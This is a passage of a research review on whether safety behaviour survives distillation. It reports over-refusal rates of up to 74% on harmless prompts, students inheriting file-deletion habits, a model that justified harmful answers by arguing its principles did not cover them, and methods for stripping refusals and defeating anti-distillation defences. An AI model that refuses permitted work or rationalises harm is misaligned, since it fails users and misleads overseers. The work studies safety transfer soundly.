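| Training data | R1's Llama 8B student: harmful (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning (%) | Qwen3 8B: harmful (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning (%) |
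|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| Direct refusals | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

STAR-1 made the R1 student safest but lowered its reasoning score by 3 points, while ThinkSafe barely lowered it. Qwen3 8B's reasoning score didn't drop with any of the methods, so the loss isn't inevitable. SafeChain made Qwen3 more harmful, probably because Qwen3 was already safer in some respects than the model that wrote the traces.

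When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from the refusals and kept only the final replies, the R1 student became less safe and worse at reasoning. The same change made a very small Qwen model slightly safer but still worse at reasoning.

### Why another model's traces tend to cost more

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for expecting a student's own traces to disturb it less. Let $P_S$ be the student's probabilities over whole replies to a prompt, and let $\alpha$ be its chance of writing one that passes the safety filter. Let $P_S^{\text{safe}}$ be the mixture of replies that remains when the filter removes the rest. For any mixture $Q$ made up only of replies that pass,

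$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_S) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_S^{\text{safe}}).$$

The first term is the change that safety itself requires, regardless of who wrote the replies. The second term is zero only if the replies have the same mixture as the student's own safe replies.

Suppose a student complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses briefly 15% of the time and refuses at length 5% of the time. Training it on its own refusals, with three brief ones for each long one, gives a divergence of $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ from its original behaviour. Training it on a teacher that refuses at length 90% of the time and briefly 10% of the time raises this to 2.56. The extra 0.95 only changes how the student refuses, without making it safer. On harmless prompts, training on a teacher's replies can change the student's style with no safety benefit.

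Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that a larger divergence tends to come with worse reasoning, though they acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student on each other's safety traces. The R1 student became safer, but both models reasoned worse, and Qwen3 lost 22.6 points. Because the two models were about the same size, the loss can't be explained by a small student struggling to follow a much larger teacher.

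The length of safety traces may matter, as well as how unfamiliar the writing is. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter traces gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

### Correcting the student as it writes

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on fixed traces adds to the safety tax even when the student model wrote them. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of a trace, although only a few tokens decide whether it refuses. When the paper compared a model given a safety instruction with the same model without one, the difference was largest in the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty, much as in shallow alignment.

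Their method, OPSA, uses on-policy distillation with a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. The teacher sees an extra instruction $c$, which encourages refusal on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. The student writes a reply $y$ to prompt $x$ without that instruction, and training reduces

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

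Where the two already agree, the sum is close to zero and the student hardly changes. There are no stored traces to filter, so the choice of instruction matters instead. Fu and colleagues tried 30 instructions and measured how often each turned the frozen model's unsafe replies into safe ones. In the three models they checked, the instructions that did this more often also produced safer students.

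When both methods adjusted all of a model's weights, OPSA scored an average of 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe across five models on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning. Reasoning scores still fell after OPSA in three of the five models, by 3.7 points in the smallest. OPSA also made Qwen3 1.7B refuse 20.8% of one set of harmless prompts, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe and none before training. The student model also has to keep writing new replies throughout OPSA training. When Lee and colleagues tested a similar method on a small model, it took 37 hours, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe.

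ThinkSafe and OPSA help imitators who are willing to make their models safe, because they can copy skill from a teacher and then elicit refusals from the student itself. The methods are less encouraging for a developer hoping to spread safety through its own traces, since both work well partly because they don't use an outside teacher. Both also need a student that already recognises harm, which a purely pretrained model may not do well enough.

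### Safer, or just more reluctant?

The low over-refusal rates in Lee and colleagues' tests may not hold up on harder prompts. Ri and colleagues retested six kinds of safety training on a harder set. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3 8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1 had much the same effect on Qwen3 but the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, whose refusals of harmless prompts fell from 44.9% to 14.8% while its compliance with harmful ones rose from 26.5% to 71.7%. A willing imitator can therefore make a fairly safe model much less safe by training it on another model's safety traces.

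The harmless examples strongly affect this balance. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse political manipulation, using refusal traces that the model had mostly written itself. Its rate of harmful replies on three general tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison, they replaced another model's answers to harmless prompts with Qwen3's own, which cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%.

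They also added pairs of similar requests, one to refuse and one to answer. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless request fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful one fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. Such pairs teach a student to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones, which examples of refusals alone can't do.

### One task, three traces

All of these methods depend on examples of harmful requests, and a careless imitator who collects coding transcripts won't have any. The caution has to be in the coding traces to reach that imitator's student model.

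Coding agents often have reason to be cautious. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent records for safety testing, includes a case where an agent deletes a membership without asking for confirmation, and the deletion also queues 14 active tickets to lose their assignments. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a web server by deleting site releases more than 30 days old. A teacher could write the reasoning trace for this task in three ways.

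| Trace | What the teacher writes |
|---|---|
| Bare | Find the release folders more than 30 days old and delete them. |
| Warning at the end | Find the release folders more than 30 days old and delete them. Deletion can't be undone, so it is wise to keep a backup. |
| Caution that does part of the work | List the folders more than 30 days old. There are six. The live site runs from one, so keep it. The permissions show that another belongs to a different team, so leave it and tell the user. Back up the other four, delete them and test the site. Some images are missing, so restore the folder that held them. |

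The first two traces give the student the same solution, which would take the site down. An imitator can delete the warning without losing anything useful. If the warning stays, the student may learn only to end its answers with warnings, like the models whose apparent second thoughts rarely affected their decisions.

In the third trace, each precaution changes what the agent does. Listing the folders reveals the one in use, the permission check protects the other team's files, and the backup makes the repair possible. If the imitator deletes these steps, the agent in the trace removes three of the six folders for no visible reason, and the student has to guess which ones to keep. If the imitator also changes the ending so that the agent deletes all six, the student learns a method that breaks the site.

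### How strongly can caution be tied to skill?

How closely caution is tied to skill depends on how often a precaution changes the result. Suppose a student that always checks succeeds at every cleanup task, while one that never checks breaks something in one task in ten. Removing the caution then lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, which an imitator would notice. If the hidden danger appears in only one task in a thousand, the drop is 0.1 points, which most tests would be too noisy to detect. Rare disasters are therefore the hardest case, even though caution matters most there. A developer could partly make up for this by choosing many training tasks in which the precautions are needed.

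The precaution also has to help with something the imitator measures. Almost any definition of success includes protecting the live site, but it may not include protecting another team's files if the imitator tests only for free disk space. When the damage falls on outsiders, the student model can lose the caution and still score perfectly on the imitator's tests.

Even if the traces keep the checking steps, the student might copy the words without using the results. A developer could test for this by changing the result of a check. For example, if the live site runs from a different folder, a student that has learned to check will spare that folder instead. Records from agents that run real commands should teach this better than imagined checks, because the command's output visibly determines the next step.

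### Why refusals can't do part of the work

A refusal ends the task, so it can't be a step towards completing it. A model therefore learns caution from traces that refuse requests, such as those for malicious code, and learns skill from separate traces that solve ordinary programming problems, where there is no reason to refuse. An imitator can keep the solutions and discard the refusals. Adding a statement to every ordinary trace that the request is harmless wouldn't help, because the solution would be the same without it.

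*SafeSteer* shows that refusal training can leave a model's general ability almost unchanged. It limited the training signal to 50 tokens from the model's vocabulary, chosen because steering towards refusal made them more likely. With 100 harmful prompts, this cut the average success rate of harmful requests against Qwen2.5 7B from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the model's average score on general ability stayed at about 69%. If developers can add refusal this separately from skill, they can probably also leave it out easily.

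Caution that helps with the work has the opposite limitation, because it also helps people who intend harm. An intruder who wants to destroy a company's files benefits from listing them first and checking permissions. A student trained on the third trace may cause fewer accidents but be more useful for deliberate harm.

Some precautions are part of a skill for some users but not for others. A professional security tester checks which systems the client has authorised, because an attack on anything else could be illegal. This check is part of the tester's job, but an intruder can skip it and lose nothing. This kind of caution is therefore easiest to remove for the people most likely to misuse the skill.

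### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have placed caution of the third kind in ordinary traces and then tested a student whose developer didn't want that caution. Tang and Yen came closest. After text distillation on correct answers from a harm-avoiding teacher, a Qwen student avoided harm to people in 58.7% of test scenarios, compared with 31.0% for a student of a harm-accepting teacher and 45.6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. But they hadn't written any precautions into the answers. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became less willing to act when only property was at risk, so they partly learned a general reluctance. Tang and Yen later tried to retrain the harm-accepting teacher's students to be safer, but didn't try to remove caution from the harm-avoiding teacher's students.

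The nearest precedent for changing the reasoning itself is work by Yan and colleagues, who removed shortcuts from mathematics traces, which made most of their models safer. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* adds indirect support. The teacher's destructive habits mainly changed what its students did when instructions were ambiguous, and the students still largely obeyed explicit prohibitions. If careful habits transfer in the same way, they would be most useful in situations that no rule covers.

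*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also altered reasoning traces, but to make models trained on them without permission learn less or carry a detectable watermark, rather than to teach caution.

In a direct test, researchers would have one teacher produce all three kinds of trace for the same tasks. They would train students built on an unrelated model on each set, then measure how well the students do the tasks and how careful they are on new ones where checking matters. A team would then try to use the third set to train an equally skilled student that doesn't check, and the researchers would record how much skill the student lost and how much money the team spent.

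## Does copied safety last when the imitator edits the data and trains further?

Copied safety usually doesn't last. Imitators who don't want the teacher's refusals can easily remove them, whether when choosing questions, editing the answers or training the student further. Later training may also weaken other kinds of caution, even if nobody intends it. No published experiment seems to have tracked a teacher's caution through all these stages. The evidence comes from each stage separately, and much of it concerns models that learned their safety from their own developers rather than by copying a teacher.

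### Questions that nobody would refuse

An imitator who wants skill in programming or chemistry can ask the teacher model only about ordinary bugs and textbook problems, and may never see a refusal, however strict the teacher is.

Training on harmless answers can still make a student model more dangerous. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful chemistry skill between the open models and an unrestricted frontier model. This supports a similar claim Anthropic made in September. So a developer can't rely on the subject of the training text to tell safe students from dangerous ones.

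### Deleting the refusals

People were already removing refusals from training data in 2023. In May of that year, programmer Simon Willison's *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* examined a public set of 70,000 instructions and answers generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Someone had cut a second version to 54,974 by deleting refusals and moralising. The page for QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, which was trained on the second version, says the aim was a model without built-in alignment, so that others could add "alignment (of any sort)" separately.

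The deletion was crude and removed 21.5% of the data. Willison found harmless answers among those deleted, including one that only pointed out that the user had forgotten to supply a text. But the deletion probably did what its maker wanted. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use models without safeguards, searched samples of 500 answers for common refusal phrases. Seven ordinary datasets averaged 58 refusals per sample, while the one stripped dataset had none. A phrase search would miss subtler warnings, so this shows only that the plain refusals were gone.

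A more careful imitator would lose much less data. In Google DeepMind's sample of 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data, Gemini or one of the models that generated Olmo's training answers refused 210. Deleting all 210 would leave 97.9% of the sample. At least 89 of them came from a dataset made for safety training, which an imitator who didn't want the safety behaviour would have no reason to use.

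A rough calculation shows what this might cost in skill. Suppose a student's test score rises by $s$ points each time the amount of data doubles. Deleting $d$ of $N$ examples then costs

$$s \log_2 \frac{N}{N-d}$$

points. If $s$ is 5, deleting 210 of 10,000 examples costs 0.15 points, and the crude deletion of 2023 costs about 1.7. Even these figures are probably too high for refusals, because a refusal contains no solution for the student to learn from.

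Many people want models without refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Most of these makers started with published weights rather than a teacher's text, but anyone who trains a student also has its weights.

### Harmless training can wear refusals away

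Suppose the student has picked up some refusals anyway. The imitator will probably train it further, if only to improve its skills. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with discovering in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions. These included 81 of the 90 versions trained on general or coding instructions, but only 3 of the 48 trained on school mathematics or medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after a short run on 1,600 instructions.

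The fine-tuned models still recognised harm, even when they refused less reliably. Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the reply began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The Qwen models that Zhu and colleagues trained on reasoning traces also recognised harm without reliably refusing. Imitators could probably restore the refusals without much trouble, but those who don't want them have no reason to.

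Shallow alignment is one proposed explanation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists others, including the idea that the much larger body of pretraining data pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

These models had learned to refuse from their own developers. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested safety copied from a teacher, SafeLM, a small model whose pretraining data contained rewritten, safer versions of dangerous web pages and many examples of refusals. The students started from an ordinary pretrained model of the same size. Some learned from the teacher's replies and probabilities, while others wrote their own replies, which the teacher corrected, as in on-policy distillation. Every model also received the same ordinary safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over four tests, before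 and after further training on school mathematics.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Student with ordinary safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 |
| Student that learned from the teacher's replies | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| Student that the teacher corrected | 0.16 | 5.16 |

The two students that learned from SafeLM looked almost equally safe at first. After the mathematics training, the student that had learned from SafeLM's replies was about three times as easy to misuse as the one that had learned from its probabilities, and no safer than a student that had never had a teacher. Outsiders can rarely use the more durable method because they rarely get a teacher's probabilities, and an imitator that doesn't want to copy the safety behaviour wouldn't choose it.

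Even that advantage disappeared once enough of the later training data was harmful. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful answers and measured compliance on a different test. With no harmful answers, the corrected student complied with 21.4% of harmful requests and the student without a teacher with 38.4%. With 10% harmful answers, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards there was no real difference. The teacher complied with only 23.2% of requests when 20% of the answers were harmful, so the student had copied the teacher's behaviour but little of its durability.

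A few contrary examples can also redirect a model's general disposition. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for sending out trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 sample decisions that fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the sample decisions clearly favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Those 164 were unusually influential because the other decisions gave no reason to prefer either motive. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a student's caution by what it says about itself.

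### What reinforcement learning rewards

The large laboratories usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Whether caution survives this depends on what the grader rewards and how cautious the student already is. Suppose a student works carefully with probability $p$ and otherwise takes a shortcut, and the grader gives the two approaches average scores of $r_{\text{careful}}$ and $r_{\text{shortcut}}$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update of size $\eta$ changes the log-odds of working carefully by about

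$$\Delta \log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx \eta \, p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{careful}} - r_{\text{shortcut}}).$$

If checking and taking the shortcut score equally well, further training doesn't change the student's caution on average. If checking prevents failures that the grader counts, the student becomes more careful. If checking only takes time, the student learns to skip it. This change is slow when the student almost never takes the shortcut, because the grader then has few shortcuts to reward. The training update scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the student checks, so it is about 250 times weaker at $p = 0.999$ than at $p = 0.5$.

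Published results are broadly consistent with this. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved reasoning without weakening safety, perhaps because such tasks rarely give a model anything to refuse. By contrast, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that rewarding accurate answers from web searches gradually undid the safety of the searches. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that safety training can limit the harm from later reinforcement learning, because a model that rarely behaves harmfully leaves little harmful behaviour to reinforce.

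An unwilling imitator can choose a reward that works against the caution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a written set of principles, including one against helping people to cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering disguised harmful requests. Halfway through this training, the models that had learned the principles gave harmful answers to 60% of disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the two rates were almost the same. When the researchers kept rewarding the model for following the principles on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

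The principles didn't vanish completely. The models with principles lied only slightly more than before, while the original model's lying increased more. But in the models with principles, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% in the original model. A student could likewise keep a teacher's cautious language and use it to justify the opposite behaviour.

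### Measuring protection too early

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers test protections against distillation too early. Most tests stop once the student has copied the teacher, but a serious imitator would then train the student further with reinforcement learning.

Their main example is a defence that alters a teacher's choice of words so that students learn less from it. They trained a very small Qwen student on the altered text, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the student's average score on three mathematics tests. The alterations also reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level.

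| Teacher's text | After distillation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Slightly altered | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Moderately altered | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Heavily altered | 13.1 | 34.3 |

The slight and moderate alterations seemed to work after distillation, but the damage disappeared after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues got a similar result for the summaries that companies show in place of their models' full reasoning traces. At first, one student model learned less from material based on the summaries than from the full traces, but the difference almost vanished with further training.

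The first result is less dramatic than it looks, because a student with no teacher reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning alone. The unaltered text had therefore added almost nothing to the final score, which left little advantage for the defence to remove. On a Llama student, which gained more from copying, some of the damage from slight and moderate alterations persisted, though the worse teacher may explain that. All the students had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics.

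The experiment suggests how to test inherited caution more than it predicts whether that caution will last. The protection in the experiment was a loss of skill, which reinforcement learning works directly to restore. Reinforcement learning puts no such pressure on caution unless caution lowers the score. But a student model that looks cautious right after distillation may not stay that way. Shang and colleagues saw this with their student models' refusals under ordinary fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have tested it for caution copied from reasoning traces.

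### Safety that shows and safety that doesn't

An imitator can edit out any safety behaviour they recognise in the model's outputs. Behaviour they can't recognise might survive editing, but the developer can't easily control whether the student model learns it at all.

Refusals are a clear example of safety behaviour that is visible in a model's outputs, and people have been deleting them from training data for years. General tendencies are harder to delete. An imitator may have to replace the answers that reveal them instead of just removing those answers. This was necessary in the blackmail experiments, but it meant changing only a few per cent of the data.

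Subtle traits don't transfer reliably from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, the inherited habit of deleting files varied greatly in strength between training runs that differed only by chance. Google DeepMind's researchers still don't know which features of the data carry traits past their filters. They suggest that once a teacher has a behaviour, passing it on becomes easier. A developer could therefore train a very careful teacher and hope its students inherit that caution, but couldn't control how much they inherit.

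Hidden traits may not survive editing either. Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing text often breaks subtle patterns in it, a known weakness of watermarks. The imitator also doesn't have to find the safety in the data, because any useful caution must eventually change what the student does. The imitator can notice that change and train against it.

The dilemma does not rule out visible caution that nobody wants to delete, such as the check for the live site in the server cleanup. Reinforcement learning could even strengthen such a check, because a student that makes it completes more tasks.

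### How much would removal have to cost?

A developer might reply that removing the safety only has to be as hard as getting the skill some other way. Measured in skill, the imitator would have to lose as much by removing the safety as it gained by copying. Javaheri and colleagues' results, again average mathematics scores, give a rough idea of that amount.

| Student | Reinforcement learning alone (%) | Distillation, then reinforcement learning (%) | Gain from copying (points) |
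|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 40.3 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.6 | 65.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.6 | 73.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 21.5 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.3 | 30.5 | 6.2 |

A loss of more than half a point would cancel the benefit of copying for the two larger Qwen students, while the Llama student would have to lose more than 6 points, about a fifth of its final score. A much stronger teacher would probably improve its students more, so it would take a larger loss to cancel the benefit. Deleting refusals would lower the score by perhaps 0.15 points, which is too little to cancel the benefit in any row.

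Removing refusals from inside a finished reasoning model can lower its scores more. Yamaguchi and colleagues typically found losses of 5% to 30% of the original score, which would take 1.5 to 9 points from the Llama student, and the upper end would be enough. But they measured the loss immediately, and further training might repair it. *Bait* (2026) describes several studies in which reinforcement learning removed a model's safety while preserving its abilities.

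Caution is more likely to last if it helps the model complete its tasks. Removing a precaution that matters in one task in ten would lower the success rate by 10 points, which is more than any of these students gained from copying. If the precaution matters in only one task in a thousand, the loss is 0.1 points, less than each of them gained. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because mathematics scores and success at computer tasks aren't directly comparable.

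Cost does less to deter an imitator from removing refusals, because deleting text is cheap. Generating substitute answers for a few per cent of a dataset is also unlikely to cost nearly as much as the alternative, the imitator's own reinforcement learning, which is usually the most expensive part of training after pretraining.

Imitators can also avoid much of the loss by removing caution selectively. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the original gpt-oss-20b learned to answer disguised harmful requests but still refused nearly all the plain ones. Someone training an agent for break-ins could likewise remove only the check for the owner's permission, which an intruder doesn't need.

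## Can a developer make its outputs useful only to students that stay safe?

No published method seems to make a model's outputs useful only to students that stay safe. The closest methods make a teacher's outputs less useful to every student, safe or not, and often worse for paying customers too. The leading companies hide their models' reasoning traces instead. Developers aim all of these measures at careless and unwilling imitators, since a company that distils its own model can switch them off.

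### Choosing words that teach badly

At most points in a reply, a model could reasonably write any of several tokens. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) had a teacher model favour the tokens that would most harm a student model trained on them.

The developer doesn't know which student an imitator will train, so it uses a small stand-in model, the proxy student. Let $\ell$ be the proxy's loss on a task the developer wants to protect, such as mathematics. Let $\Delta(y)$ be how much that loss would rise if the proxy took one training step on token $y$. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

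$$P(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log P_T(y) + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\right),$$

where $P_T$ is the teacher's ordinary probability, $\tau$ is the temperature (which sets how random the choice is) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. When $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher writes as usual.

Calculating $\Delta$ exactly would take a training step and a full test for every word in the vocabulary, at every position. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They made a second copy of the proxy and moved its weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises $\ell$ fastest, so the copy is slightly worse at mathematics. Apart from a constant factor,

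$$\Delta(y) \approx \frac{\log P_{\text{worse copy}}(y) - \log P_{\text{proxy}}(y)}{\epsilon}.$$

A token gets a high score if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the original proxy does. Each token the teacher writes requires only two extra predictions from a small model.

The researchers tested antidistillation sampling on mathematics, with a Qwen model distilled from R1 as the teacher, another Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The student ended up worse than it was without distillation, while the teacher still got 70% of its answers right. A developer can also make traces less useful to a student by raising the temperature, but the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before this made the student worse than it was without distillation.

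Accuracy doesn't measure whether the traces are readable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives examples in which antidistillation sampling inserted random tokens or kept repeating one character. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of these defences should also cover fluency and usability. Rewriting finished traces can have a stronger effect on students. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, students trained on rewritten traces scored about 10% on a hard general-knowledge test, which is close to guessing.

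### Blending the teacher with a weaker model

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a contest between teacher and student. The teacher can change its outputs only so far before they stop being useful to customers, and the student can choose which outputs to learn from. If $v(x, y)$ is the value to a student of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the teacher's best response is to multiply the probability of each reply by $e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$. Antidistillation sampling approximates this rule and measures a reply's value by how much it would improve the proxy.

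Their own defence uses a cheaper measure of value, which is how much more likely the teacher finds a reply than the proxy student does:

$$v(x,y) = \log P_T(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x).$$

Substituting this into the rule, and writing $\gamma$ for the strength, gives

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P_T(y \mid x)^{1-\gamma}\, P_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}.$$

This is called a product of experts, because it multiplies the two models' probabilities together.

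Suppose a teacher has two possible solutions to a problem. One uses a clever shortcut, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.8 while the proxy gives it 0.1. The other is a routine calculation, to which the teacher gives 0.2 and the proxy 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the products are

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.28, \qquad \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.42.$$

Dividing each value by their sum gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so the teacher writes the shortcut half as often as before. Both students and customers therefore get less of what the student couldn't already do. In practice, the defence blends the models' probabilities one token at a time, because comparing all possible replies would take far too long.

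### Students that choose what to study

In earlier tests, the student gave every trace equal weight. Allouah and colleagues also trained a student that weighted each trace in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ measures how much the trace would help on the task and $\eta$ sets how selective the student is. This student gave little weight to traces that had broken down into repeated words. The table shows the results on school mathematics, with the same teacher, proxy and student models that Savani and colleagues used.

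| Teacher's outputs | Teacher's score (%) | Student that learns equally from all traces (%) | Student that favours useful traces (%) | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered accuracy by 23 points for a student trained on every trace, but by only 5 for one trained on a selection of them. Both defences lowered the teacher's accuracy by about as much as the selectively trained student's. On harder problems, both cut the first student's score from 15% to 9%, but the selectively trained student still scored 13%. That student's training didn't use new or rewritten answers, so an imitator who added them could probably recover more accuracy.

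The product of experts also left the teacher's reasoning easier to check, according to an AI judge whose ratings agreed fairly well with a person's on 30 traces. But none of these tests included reinforcement learning after distillation. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, that extra training removed much of the effect of antidistillation sampling.

### Paraphrases, wrong answers and missing work

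A developer can also leave the teacher unchanged and alter its replies. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared nine versions of this approach. The teacher was Qwen3 14B, and the student, a smaller Qwen chat model, trained on 10,000 of the teacher's replies. The table shows the strongest version of each type. The last column is the share of the teacher's mathematics score that customers would lose.

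| Change to the replies | Student's mathematics (%) | Student's coding (%) | Teacher's mathematics score lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | – |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 7.9 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 23.5 |
| Replies cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 13.0 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 83.9 |

Removing the working was the only change that did the student much harm, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that these changes have little effect on coding because a program contains its own solution, with or without an explanation. The apparent gains in coding amount to four problems or fewer. Wrong answers mostly hurt the student's conversation score, which fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

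The result for removing the working needs some caution because the process probably damaged many of the answers too. Deleting the steps from a finished solution shouldn't change the answer, yet the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. If the answers were damaged, the student learned partly from bad solutions. If a company hid its model's reasoning but returned the answer intact, its customers wouldn't lose that accuracy, and students might not be hurt as much either.

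Jiang concludes more broadly that rewriting an answer preserves what a student can learn from it, as long as the answer stays correct and keeps its meaning. The evidence comes from a single pair of related models, but the conclusion also matters for safety. If a student learns mainly from the meaning of a solution, caution that exists only in the wording will be easy to lose.

### Changing the teacher's style

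Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tried to avoid disadvantaging customers by altering replies only for users a detector flagged as distillers. They pushed the activations of Gemma 3 12B towards one of four styles, much as other researchers have steered refusals. The styles are informal scratch work, dense jargon, starting with an irrelevant topic, and following a wrong method before correcting it. The style changes from request to request so that an imitator can't just learn to remove one pattern.

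Mixing the four styles lowered students' accuracy by about 6% to 12% on two mathematics tests, while the teacher's fell only slightly. The irrelevant openings alone cut one student's accuracy by up to 32%. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that the style changes had an overall effect comparable to that of antidistillation sampling, but left out the final answer in 1.0% of replies, compared with 19.5% for antidistillation sampling. Strong steering could still introduce errors, as when the teacher rounded too early and gave someone's pay as $9.96 instead of $10.

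The defence fails against an imitator who cleans the data with a capable model. An older paraphrasing program didn't help the students, but Qwen2.5 14B, told to remove irrelevant material and keep every calculation, made the traces easy to learn from again. That model was about as large as the teacher, whereas an imitator copying a leading model would have to use a model weaker than the teacher. But cleaning up a solution is much easier than finding it, so a weaker model might be good enough.

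This approach also depends heavily on the detector. When only half of the training replies had an altered style, students did about as well as those trained on unaltered replies. Some of the laboratories Anthropic accused in 2026 had bought other people's transcripts or passed on their own customers' requests, and such traffic would be hard to tell from ordinary use. If the detector wrongly flagged an innocent customer, that customer would get worse replies without being told why.

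### What a binding scheme would need

All of these defences reduce the student's skill whether or not the student is safe. A binding scheme would have to treat safe and unsafe students differently.

| Teacher's outputs | Skill of a student that keeps the safety | Skill of a student that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | High | High |
| Altered to prevent distillation | Low | Low |
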